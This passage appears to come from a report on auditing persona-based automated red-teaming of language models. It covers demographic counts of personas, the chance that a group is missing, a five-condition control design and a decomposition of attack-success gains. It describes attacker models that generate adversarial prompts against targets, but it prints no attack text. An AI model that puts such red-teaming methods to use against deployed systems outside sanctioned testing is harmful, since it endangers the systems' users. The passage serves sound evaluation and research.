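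An audit can start with the personas alone. For each characteristic, the tester counts how many personas belong to each group and how many don't specify it, and notes which groups never appear. "Unspecified" needs its own category because a persona whose description doesn't mention disability isn't necessarily able-bodied. The tester then compares the counts with figures for the intended users.

Chance can explain some absences. If a group makes up a share p of the population, a random sample of n personas will contain none of its members with probability

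(1 − p)^n

PCAP uses six personas for each goal. A group that makes up 13% of the population will be missing from 43% of random sets of that size. With 200 personas, as in PersonaTeaming's expert run, a group that makes up 1% will be missing 13% of the time, and a group that makes up 5% almost never. If a group's share of the population is p, about 3/p personas are enough to make its absence by chance unlikely, which is roughly 300 personas for a 1% group.

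The second part of the audit tests what the personas contribute to the attacks. It needs at least five versions of the same attack:

| Version | What the attacker model receives with the seed prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | Nothing more | The starting point |
| Irrelevant text | A random passage of similar length that describes nobody | The effect of any added text |
| Sampled facts | Age, job and other details drawn from population data | The effect of basic facts about a person |
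| Model-written persona | The same facts, with a life story by one model | What that model adds |
| Second generator | The same facts, with a life story by another model | Whether the result depends on the generator |

All five should have the same seed prompts, assigned tactics, target, judge and length limit, and the same total number of queries, for the reasons that PCAP's results made clear. The irrelevant text supplies the kind of control that the PCAP and AutoRed experiments lacked. The gain from a persona then splits into two parts:

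persona − none = (irrelevant text − none) + (persona − irrelevant text)

If success rises from 10% to 18% with the passage and to 20% with the persona, only 2 of the persona's 10 added points need to be attributed to its describing a person. The same subtraction works for any measure of variety.

Swapping the personas between two attacker models, as Li and colleagues did with their simulated voters, would show whether a bias comes from the description or from the model that acts it out. The tester should also count the groups among the personas, among the prompts that the attacker agreed to write, and among the successful attacks. If a group is present at first but missing later, the attacker may have refused to write its prompts, the target may have resisted them better, or the judge may have overlooked the harm. Reading a sample of the lost cases would show which of these happened.

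For malicious personas, the tester can instead list in advance the kinds of attacker the test should include, based on misuse reports and advice from people with relevant experience. The tester can then count how many of those kinds the generator produces unprompted.
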